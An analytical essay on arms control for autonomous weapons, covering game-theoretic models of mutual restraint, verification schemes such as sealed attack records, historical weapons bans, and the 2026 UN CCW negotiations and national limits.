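Ending the fight could be difficult too. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that this fails if nobody can explain why a system fired or guarantee that it will not fire again. They add that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Much of their evidence comes from language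 models in simulated crises and is weak evidence about a boat's targeting software, but the problem of explaining an accident applies to both.

Many participants in UN discussions in 2026 also raised the risk of unintended escalation, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that without shared rules, a spiral of accidents and miscalculations will probably soon follow. There is no publicly confirmed case of a battle that began this way.

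If accidents are harmful enough, T falls below R and the game changes. Suppose delegating alone scores only 2. Each state then does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival restrains, restraining scores 3 and delegating scores 2; if the rival delegates, restraining scores 0 and delegating scores 1. Neither state gains by cheating on a limit the other keeps, so each needs assurance that the other will restrain, rather than a threat of punishment. If A believes that B will restrain with probability p, restraint scores 3p on average and delegation scores 2p + (1 − p). Restraint does at least as well if p is at least one half. Hotlines, visits and advance notice of exercises might provide that much confidence.

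Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states may want even their adversaries to keep people in control, because a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous. That seems right for nuclear launch, where one side's mistake could destroy both. The argument is less convincing for attack drones in Ukraine, where jamming gives each army a clear reason to hand control to machines, regardless of what the other does.

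### What the game leaves out

Real governments do not know one another's scores, and there are more than two of them. A limit between the United States and China would depend on what Russia did. The game also leaves out false accusations. If a yearly check of each rival has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, an agreement between two honest states has only about a 45% chance of surviving 20 years. Permanent retaliation is therefore too harsh a rule, and states need a way to investigate an accusation before they act on it.

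Uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for instance during a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to a 2026 book described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

Inspections can endanger the state that allows them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that a deal needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns how to attack. Suppose a deal needs a 50% chance of detecting cheating, but one state will accept only enough inspections for a 30% chance, because more would reveal gaps in its air defences. The two states then cannot make a deal, even if both are honest.

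Without this problem, Coe and Vaynman find that some level of monitoring would support a deal, however tempting the weapon is. Their model lets a state reward its rival for restraint with concessions, which the simple game does not allow, and this is why the result for T = 30 is different. They also point out that the rival would arm if there were no deal, so a perfectly monitored deal leaves nobody worse off.

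Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support the idea. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, and they think this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

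### One software change

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to check than limits on battleships because an outside observer cannot see whether a person or software chooses a drone's targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making some supervised weapons fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Such a weapon, like the Altius drone, already finds and tracks targets but waits for an operator's approval, and removing that requirement would not change how it looks.

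An inspector might read the code and confirm that the weapon waits for its operator, but the army could load a different version onto thousands of weapons the next day. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider inspections a weak solution until this problem is solved. They mention continuously monitoring the software or building the restriction into the hardware as future possibilities.

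Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the nuclear warheads. No comparable instrument can detect whether a drone will attack without human approval.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that arms control had almost always failed when the military version was hard to tell from the civilian one and both armies and the civilian economy used the technology widely. In those cases, inspectors have to see a great deal to detect cheating, and what they see reveals other secrets. Drones and cyber weapons are both in this "dead zone", so a treaty that limits drones in general is less likely to work. A rule about how armies use drones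 might be easier to check, if someone could establish after an attack who had chosen the target.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed a scheme to do this. Armies would keep their remotely operated weapons but would have to prove that a person had controlled each attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
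2. Software turns this record into a short code called a hash. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, its hash will no longer match. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The army keeps the record.
4. Another glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing. The console also sends its code to this box immediately after the command, as evidence that the two were connected.
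5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes.
6. Later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

Altmann expects the last step to be delayed by months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help an enemy in battle. The organisation could pick attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. It would catch an army that had altered a record, or a weapon that had fired before anyone gave the command. Someone who stole all the codes would learn nothing useful, though the records eventually handed over could reveal armies' tactics and the quality of their sensors.

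A hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the record was honest in the first place. An army could have an operator press the button whenever the software highlighted a target. The video would show how briefly the operator had looked, and so could expose an approval as hasty as those the Israeli officers described. But if software like Lavender had put the target on a list days earlier, the console's record might not show how the target got there.

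Jamming is a bigger problem. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself in the attack should first send its data to the control station, but jamming can block that transmission. A drone without an antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could not send anything. The treaty could treat a missing record as evidence of cheating, but units that complied but lost their radio links would also look guilty.

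Random checks would work well if armies registered every attack. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them autonomous. If the organisation examines 100 records at random, it has a 63% chance of picking at least one autonomous attack, and with 300 records the chance is 95%. But a cheating army would leave those attacks off the register, so the organisation would have to start from wreckage and witness reports, and then ask the army for the matching code.

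Altmann says the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. This is plausible for a large military drone but less so for a very cheap one. He accepts that the scheme needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### Other checks and what they give away

No single check covers every kind of violation, and the most revealing checks are usually the hardest for armies to accept.

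| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the software | An autonomous mode in the version inspected | A version loaded afterwards | Code, including flaws an enemy could exploit |
| Watching tests and exercises | Reactions too fast for a person, or more groups of drones than the operators could direct | A mode the army switches off for the day | Tactics and performance |
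| Sealed records | Altered records, or firing before a command | Unregistered weapons and empty approvals | What operators and sensors saw in the chosen attacks |
| Banning a visible type of weapon | Possession of that type | Autonomy in permitted weapons | Little beyond numbers and locations |
| Investigating incidents | Code and components in the wreckage | Encrypted software, or attacks that leave no usable wreckage | Details of the attack and of any recovered technology |

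Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state could hardly hide. Their argument is still reasonable for large aircraft and ships, but less so for small drones, which an army can test at the front, as a Ukrainian unit reportedly did in 2024. Observers can see how a ship behaves near other ships, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably could not observe whether a state had kept AI out of its nuclear command.

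A ban on a visible type of weapon could be checked without inspecting software. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties took this approach with missiles, banning or limiting whole classes because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban like this would also take away weapons that people control. Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, but he thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. States could instead ban armed drones that have no radio link. Inspectors could partly check this by looking for an antenna, although a dummy one would be cheap.

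Methods designed to check the development of the largest AI models would be of little use here. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that satellites, energy data and financial records can reveal large AI facilities but have limited ability to detect violations in software. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, provided states prepare well in advance. But an attack drone can run its targeting software on a single consumer module.

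Investigators could learn a lot from wreckage if the software is unencrypted, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions allow inquiries into suspected violations. Campaign groups also run their own monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the landmine treaty's de facto verification system. Investigators of a drone attack would need to reach the site before one side removed the evidence, and whoever controlled the ground could refuse them access.

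Several imperfect checks could together deter cheating. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on a combination of sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 20% chance of catching a cheat, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. In the game, that chance of detection would easily deter a patient state (d = 0.9) and would almost be enough to deter an impatient one (d = 0.5).

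### Lasers, mines and germs

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable.

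But treaties can succeed without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth note that many states still observe the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, although it has no formal verification. They think a weapon's military value most influences whether states want a limit, but how horrible people find the weapon also matters. A limit is also more likely to work if it is clear, if states can see whether others are complying, and if only a few states need to agree.

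| Weapon and year of the ban | Military value | Visibility | Verification | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since temporary dazzling has a similar effect | Injuries would be noticeable | No formal system | All three have joined |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, but higher for states that fear invasion | High once mines injure people, lower for hidden stocks | Reports, inquiries and outside monitoring | None has joined |
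| Biological weapons, 1972 | Uncertain, because they are hard to control | Low, since the research resembles medicine | No inspections | All three have joined |
| Autonomous weapons, no ban | High where radio links fail | Low, since only the software may differ | Proposals only | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

The ban on blinding lasers is encouraging because states agreed on it before such weapons were in wide use. But armies gave up very little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states would give up a weapon they badly want.

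The mine ban is better evidence of that, because many armies destroyed mines they had considered useful. In 2025, though, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. In the terms of the game, both the value of having mines and the danger of being the only side without them had risen. The ban on cluster munitions, which the three great powers also refused to join, shows a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues believe the ban has damaged the reputation of countries that use these weapons, but acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have used them openly.

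Biological weapons are the most worrying comparison. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. States tried to add a verification protocol but failed in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the overlap with peaceful biology. Autonomous weapons have all these problems too. Most states have probably stayed out of germ warfare because the weapons are abhorrent and could infect their own people. Neither reason applies as strongly to a drone that hits tanks.

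Great powers will also be hard to bring into a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that in October the United States and Russia were among only five states to vote against a UN committee's call for negotiations, and that either can block a treaty in a forum that works by consensus.

The wording of a limit also affects whether states keep it. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and on bombing cities. "No machine may choose a human target" is easier to remember than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it still allows missile defences. But an army can follow the wording of a simple rule while defeating its purpose. The Hague Declarations of 1899 banned projectiles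 filled with gas, so in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. An army today could comply on paper by having people approve a machine's targets without assessing them. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to identify combatants and weigh civilian harm without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they lack it.

### Would limits bind only the law-abiding?

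The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile governments will not give up weapons they consider essential. It adds that Washington is usually reluctant to point out their cheating or act on it, because it wants to protect the agreement. If this is right, an honest state would be the only one to hold back and would score 0.

The repeated game does not rely on good faith, since both states restrain themselves only because cheating would leave them worse off. But the objection about Washington's reluctance is serious. Detecting violations achieves nothing if the government ignores them, so q must be the chance that a rival both detects cheating and responds to it. If inspectors catch half of all violations but the government acts on only one in ten of those cases, q is 0.05, just below the level needed to restrain even a patient state facing a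 small temptation. States should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to a violation, such as by suspending their own restraint.

This kind of reciprocity has worked between armies. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Nazi Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. Syria's Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people without fear of retaliation. A treaty that depended only on the threat of reprisal would likewise do little to protect protesters from a government's autonomous weapons.

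A state that would cheat on a treaty would probably also build the weapons without one. The drawback of a limit is therefore what honest states give up, and they could reduce it by keeping jammers, interceptors and human-controlled weapons. They could also keep autonomous software ready in case a rival cheats. But a state that keeps such software ready looks just like one preparing to cheat, so this precaution could destroy the trust the limit depends on.

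Japan's experience with firearms shows how badly restraint can end when a rival isn't bound by it. From the early 1600s, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths under its control and let production dwindle. This worked for about 250 years because one government ruled all the potential rivals within Japan. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay with cannons that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal guns were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

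The risk to a state that keeps a limit while its rival cheats therefore depends on the limit. A country with missile submarines at sea would lose little by keeping people in charge of nuclear launch, even if its rival secretly automated its own launch decisions. On the front in Ukraine, where radio signals are jammed, an army that gave up autonomous targeting while its enemy kept it could lose ground long before inspectors had examined any records.

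## The United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. More than half had supported negotiating binding rules, but the convention's procedure lets a few states block such talks.

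### How the convention adopts rules

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty whose prohibitions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. To make a new protocol, the parties normally give a group of experts a written mandate that sets its task and meeting days. The group drafts a text, a conference of the parties adopts it, and each government then decides whether to join. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it.

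The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any state can block a protocol by objecting, even though it would not have to join it. A state can also object much earlier, to the mandate or to the experts' report. Løvold points out that the parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

If each of the 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28% (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Governments watch one another, however, and a small state that blocked a popular text alone would come under heavy pressure. The practical difficulty is the few military powers that can withstand such pressure. But if a rule does pass, those powers have at least declined to oppose it, which gives it some weight with the armies that most need restraining.

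### From the first talks to a draft

Campaigners have demanded binding rules since 2013, and experts began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. At a review conference in 2021, most states wanted to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which won little support, and the conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022.

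In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states that disagreed about which to pursue could work on the same text.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks, which took 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He collected states' proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 states held that view, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

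On Thursday 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left in the final week, the chair circulated a revised report and asked delegations not to list everything they would have liked. The most disputed paragraphs, on the role of the human, went to an informal meeting that evening. On Friday the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. The group adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday, although it is officially dated Friday 4 September.

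### What the experts agreed

The adopted report begins by defining the weapons it covers as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a UN transcript, the chair said before the adoption that he understood this definition to depend on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. If states accept the chair's reading, an army could not avoid the definition by leaving a drone's autonomous mode switched off, though outsiders would still struggle to find out that the mode existed.

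The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as an enemy formation that the attack's planners have identified, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a category remains within the definition. A drone that searches for "military trucks" would therefore be covered, while one that follows a truck its pilot has marked apparently would not. The boundary is less clear if an officer designates a whole brigade spread over many kilometres and lets the weapon find the vehicles, because the software still determines which crew dies.

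Lavender does not attack anyone, so it is not a weapon system under this definition, even if officers approve its recommendations in seconds. Nuclear command is also excluded, because the convention covers only conventional weapons. In 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority, adopted a Mexican proposal on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents.

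The following week, the chair summarized the rest of the report for delegates, in remarks transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies and sets out related prohibitions and restrictions. It requires human judgement and control, and specifies measures for exercising them. It also sets out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The final elements concern responsibility and accountability.

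The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), a draft from December 2025, shows the kind of detail states had been discussing, though they never agreed to it. The draft would bar armies from using weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. To keep control, armies would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also ensure that the weapon could be deactivated in time and could not significantly change its own mission. Commanders and operators would need training, and states would need ways to investigate possible violations.

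Several parts of that draft were later dropped, as was some wording that negotiators had added after it. The table draws on the drafts, the chair's explanations, and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft (not agreed) | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully | States would refrain, with an exception for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
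| Design and development | States would take the rules into account in both | Negotiators removed the references |
| Law that human control should serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Negotiators narrowed the scope |
| Ethics | Commanders would give "due regard" to ethical considerations | Negotiators removed the reference |
| Permitted targets | Military objects, within a defined perimeter | The July draft no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature |
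| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No mention of these terms | They were in the July draft, but negotiators removed them in September |

The chair explained why a paragraph was removed, the first deletion in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but using "should" instead might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted losing the paragraph, and the chair suggested that it could return in later negotiations.

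The deletion of "design and development" may matter because, if rules apply only to use, the officer who activates a weapon must find any faults that developers built into its target profile or confidence threshold. Without a reliability requirement, the officer also has less reason to expect test results that would reveal those faults.

Human Rights Watch says that the report now refers only to humanitarian law. The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could also include some human rights duties, because these still apply in war. Neither version covers police use of such weapons.

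States have also begun to interpret the remaining words. Türkiye joined the consensus but said that "control" does not mean constant direct human control, and that a system may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander who approves an area and a list of target types before launch may have exercised all the control the report requires. Austria accepted the same sentence but would be unlikely to agree with that reading, because it wants a person to remain in control of these weapons.

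### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC thinks the agreed elements are a good start but would not be enough for a treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on developing or using any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines.

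The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that the weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals, and to police forces, which could rarely use them under human rights law.

A second proposal would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Unlike a bus or truck carrying soldiers, these are unlikely to be in civilian use by the time the weapon arrives. This rule would have forbidden sending a self-targeting drone to hunt for propane tanks at a petrol station, as Russian operators probably did in Zaporizhzhia.

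The ban would not stop autonomous weapons from killing people. A drone that attacks a tank kills its crew, and the ICRC would allow this, subject to its other restrictions. An army could object that banning attacks on infantry but not on tanks makes little moral sense, because the crew may be as young and frightened as the infantry walking behind. The distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, because software can recognise a tank far more easily than it can recognise surrender, and is less likely to mistake a civilian for a tank than for a soldier.

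Allowing autonomous drones to attack only military equipment would still considerably reduce their military usefulness. On a front where soldiers move on foot and drones lose their radio links, commanders would have to use other weapons against infantry. States that expect to fight such a war have an obvious reason to resist this limit.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It said that humanitarian law already applied, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Russia also called the CCW the best forum and said taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

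The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026). In October it proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. This is consistent with the code of conduct it wanted in 2021. Voluntary guidance can help a state that wants to train its officers well, but it gives rivals little reason to trust one another.

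Israel has also maintained that existing law is enough. India has argued that a treaty would be premature and that discussions belong in the CCW. Türkiye went further than either in September, saying that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It wanted any text not to restrict research or require states to share source code or training data. The last point reflects a reasonable worry about inspections, but a treaty could require human control without giving anyone access to code.

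China's position is less clear. It welcomed the GGE report, says it supports developing rules, and favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this calculated ambiguity. In 2021 China supported prohibiting only the use of these weapons, which would still let states develop and stockpile them.

Austria, one of the treaty's main supporters, argues that without agreed rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a clear aim will not resolve the differences. This directly counters Russia's argument. If states may choose their own forms of control, one army's 20-second approval and another's careful investigation could both count as human judgement.

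Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be directed at a military target, so a protocol that only repeated these rules would add little for many states. However, existing law does not clearly forbid the use of autonomous weapons that select people as targets, and it does not require armies to limit how long such weapons may search. Whether it is enough therefore depends on whether states want those limits. A protocol could also put some duties in writing for governments that never joined the main 1977 treaty on the conduct of hostilities, including the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, if they accepted it.

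### The vote of October 2026

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the resolutions have become more demanding.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Collect states' views in a report |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Hold talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements with a view to future negotiations |
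| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The five countries that voted against on 29 October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. In 2023, by the UN's count, the opponents were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. The United States voted in favour that year, while Israel and North Korea abstained. Part of this shift may reflect the stronger wording in 2026, because the 2023 text asked for a report, which commits a government to almost nothing.

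The 163 votes are strong evidence that most states want negotiations, but weaker evidence that they all want a treaty. The resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying its legal nature, and asked for negotiations inside the CCW. The 76 states that Human Rights Watch counts as supporting negotiations on the GGE's text are a better guide to which states are most committed.

### Elaborate, not negotiate

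There were several proposals before the review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The American plan would have taken five years and produced a voluntary arrangement.

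The conference adopted Schialer's timetable but not his commitment to a protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, under the mandate, the GGE will develop an instrument by consensus within two years and recommend what its legal nature should be, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

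Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says the conference chose "develop" instead. Other English-language reports use "elaborate", and both words probably translate the same French verb. Negotiating an agreement implies that governments will bargain over commitments and eventually accept some, but officials can elaborate a text without conceding that it will commit anyone.

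The 2021 conference also used the word "elaborate" when it told experts to work on "possible measures", but no treaty talks followed. In 2023 the task was to elaborate elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. This is real but very slow progress in a process that requires everyone's consent, and states could still finish in 2028 with non-binding guidelines.

Reports differ on who did most to weaken the agreement. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says that advocacy groups blamed obstruction "largely by Russia", though activists also accused the United States. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) says that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, watered down the agreement. RTS names only the United States and Russia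 as opposing binding rules, and Thöni did not identify the delegations that rejected the word "negotiate".

Some of the confusion comes from conflating two events. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the experts' text in September, whereas the reports above concern the mandate in November. The public record clearly shows that both countries opposed a commitment to binding rules. But much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and a consensus decision leaves no list of votes, so the record does not show whether either country would have given way if the other had.

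Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia was also in a separate dispute over procedure, trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Nakamitsu later said that procedural disagreements had prevented any review of how states implement the convention, but she did not say who was responsible.

### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process after the CCW's failure in 2021, pointing to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In both cases, states dissatisfied with the CCW wrote a treaty among themselves. Canada began the mine negotiations in October 1996, and governments signed the treaty 14 months later.

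The General Assembly offers another route, because it can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. But the main arms exporters had already taken part in negotiating that text. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also came from a UN conference that could vote, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

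A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks could include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which a Russian or American objection would probably block there. It would bind members that buy weapons as well as those that make them, and it could discourage companies in member states from selling to non-members. It might also set a norm that influences governments that don't join, as the landmine treaty did to some extent.

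But a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps China. A treaty that Russia ignores would not protect a Ukrainian civilian from a Russian drone. Members that border one of those powers might also leave, since several of Russia's neighbours moved to leave the mine ban in 2025 for that reason. Even sympathetic governments may prefer to stay in Geneva. Britain describes the CCW as uniquely suited to this work because it brings together legal, military and technical experts.

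The choice is therefore partly between strong rules and wide membership. A protocol acceptable to every state might only restate existing law, while a treaty with strong prohibitions might apply mainly to states that were unlikely to break them. Such a treaty would still be useful, because autonomous weapons are cheap and will spread beyond a few great powers. A ban among 80 or 100 states could restrain many future users, even if it did not restrain the largest current ones.

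A credible plan to negotiate elsewhere might also persuade reluctant states to accept a modest protocol within the CCW, provided that the plan's supporters are ready to carry it out. Russia's insistence that other forums would be counterproductive suggests that it values a process in which it has a veto. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the convention.

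Waiting until 2028 could delay a treaty's entry into force. The CCW's 2003 protocol took three years to enter into force, so at the same pace one adopted in November 2028 might take effect in late 2031. The mine ban took 29 months from the start of Canada's initiative to its entry into force. At that speed, supporters who began an outside process in January 2027 could have a treaty in force by June 2029. If they waited for the CCW to fail first, the treaty would take effect in 2031.

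## Limits adopted by states and companies without a treaty

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to produce an instrument, which may be voluntary. For now, most limits that go beyond existing law come from governments and companies acting alone or making promises to one another. Few of these limits are legally binding, and whoever made them can usually change them.

| Limit | What it rules out | Does it bind anyone? | Who can change it | Who can check it |
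|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Autonomous weapons that leave too little room for human judgment or skip a required review | Yes, the US military | The Pentagon | Congress, in part |
| China's criteria (2022) | Lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning | No | China | Nobody |
| Anthropic's terms of use | Fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance | Customers who accept them | Anthropic, or both sides by contract | Anthropic, with difficulty |
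| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Leaving the decision to use them to AI | No | Either government | Nobody |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Very little outright, since it mostly lists good practices | No | The states that endorse it | Nobody |
| REAIM summit documents (from 2023) | Very little outright | No | Each new summit | Nobody |
| Trump-Xi understanding (2026) | Major military action without a human, by the American account | No | Either government | Nobody |

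### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the phrase covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. An officer who knows a drone's test results could satisfy it by sending the drone to spend an hour searching an empty valley for tanks, without seeing the tank it hits. Sending the same drone over a city for a day might not satisfy the directive, but it sets no maximum time or area.

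More concretely, it requires a special review in which senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot. They also look for evidence from realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

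The exemptions from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, so even one that targets people could enter service if the officials approved it.

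The directive is an internal order that binds American forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves. The directive gives foreign governments no inspection rights.

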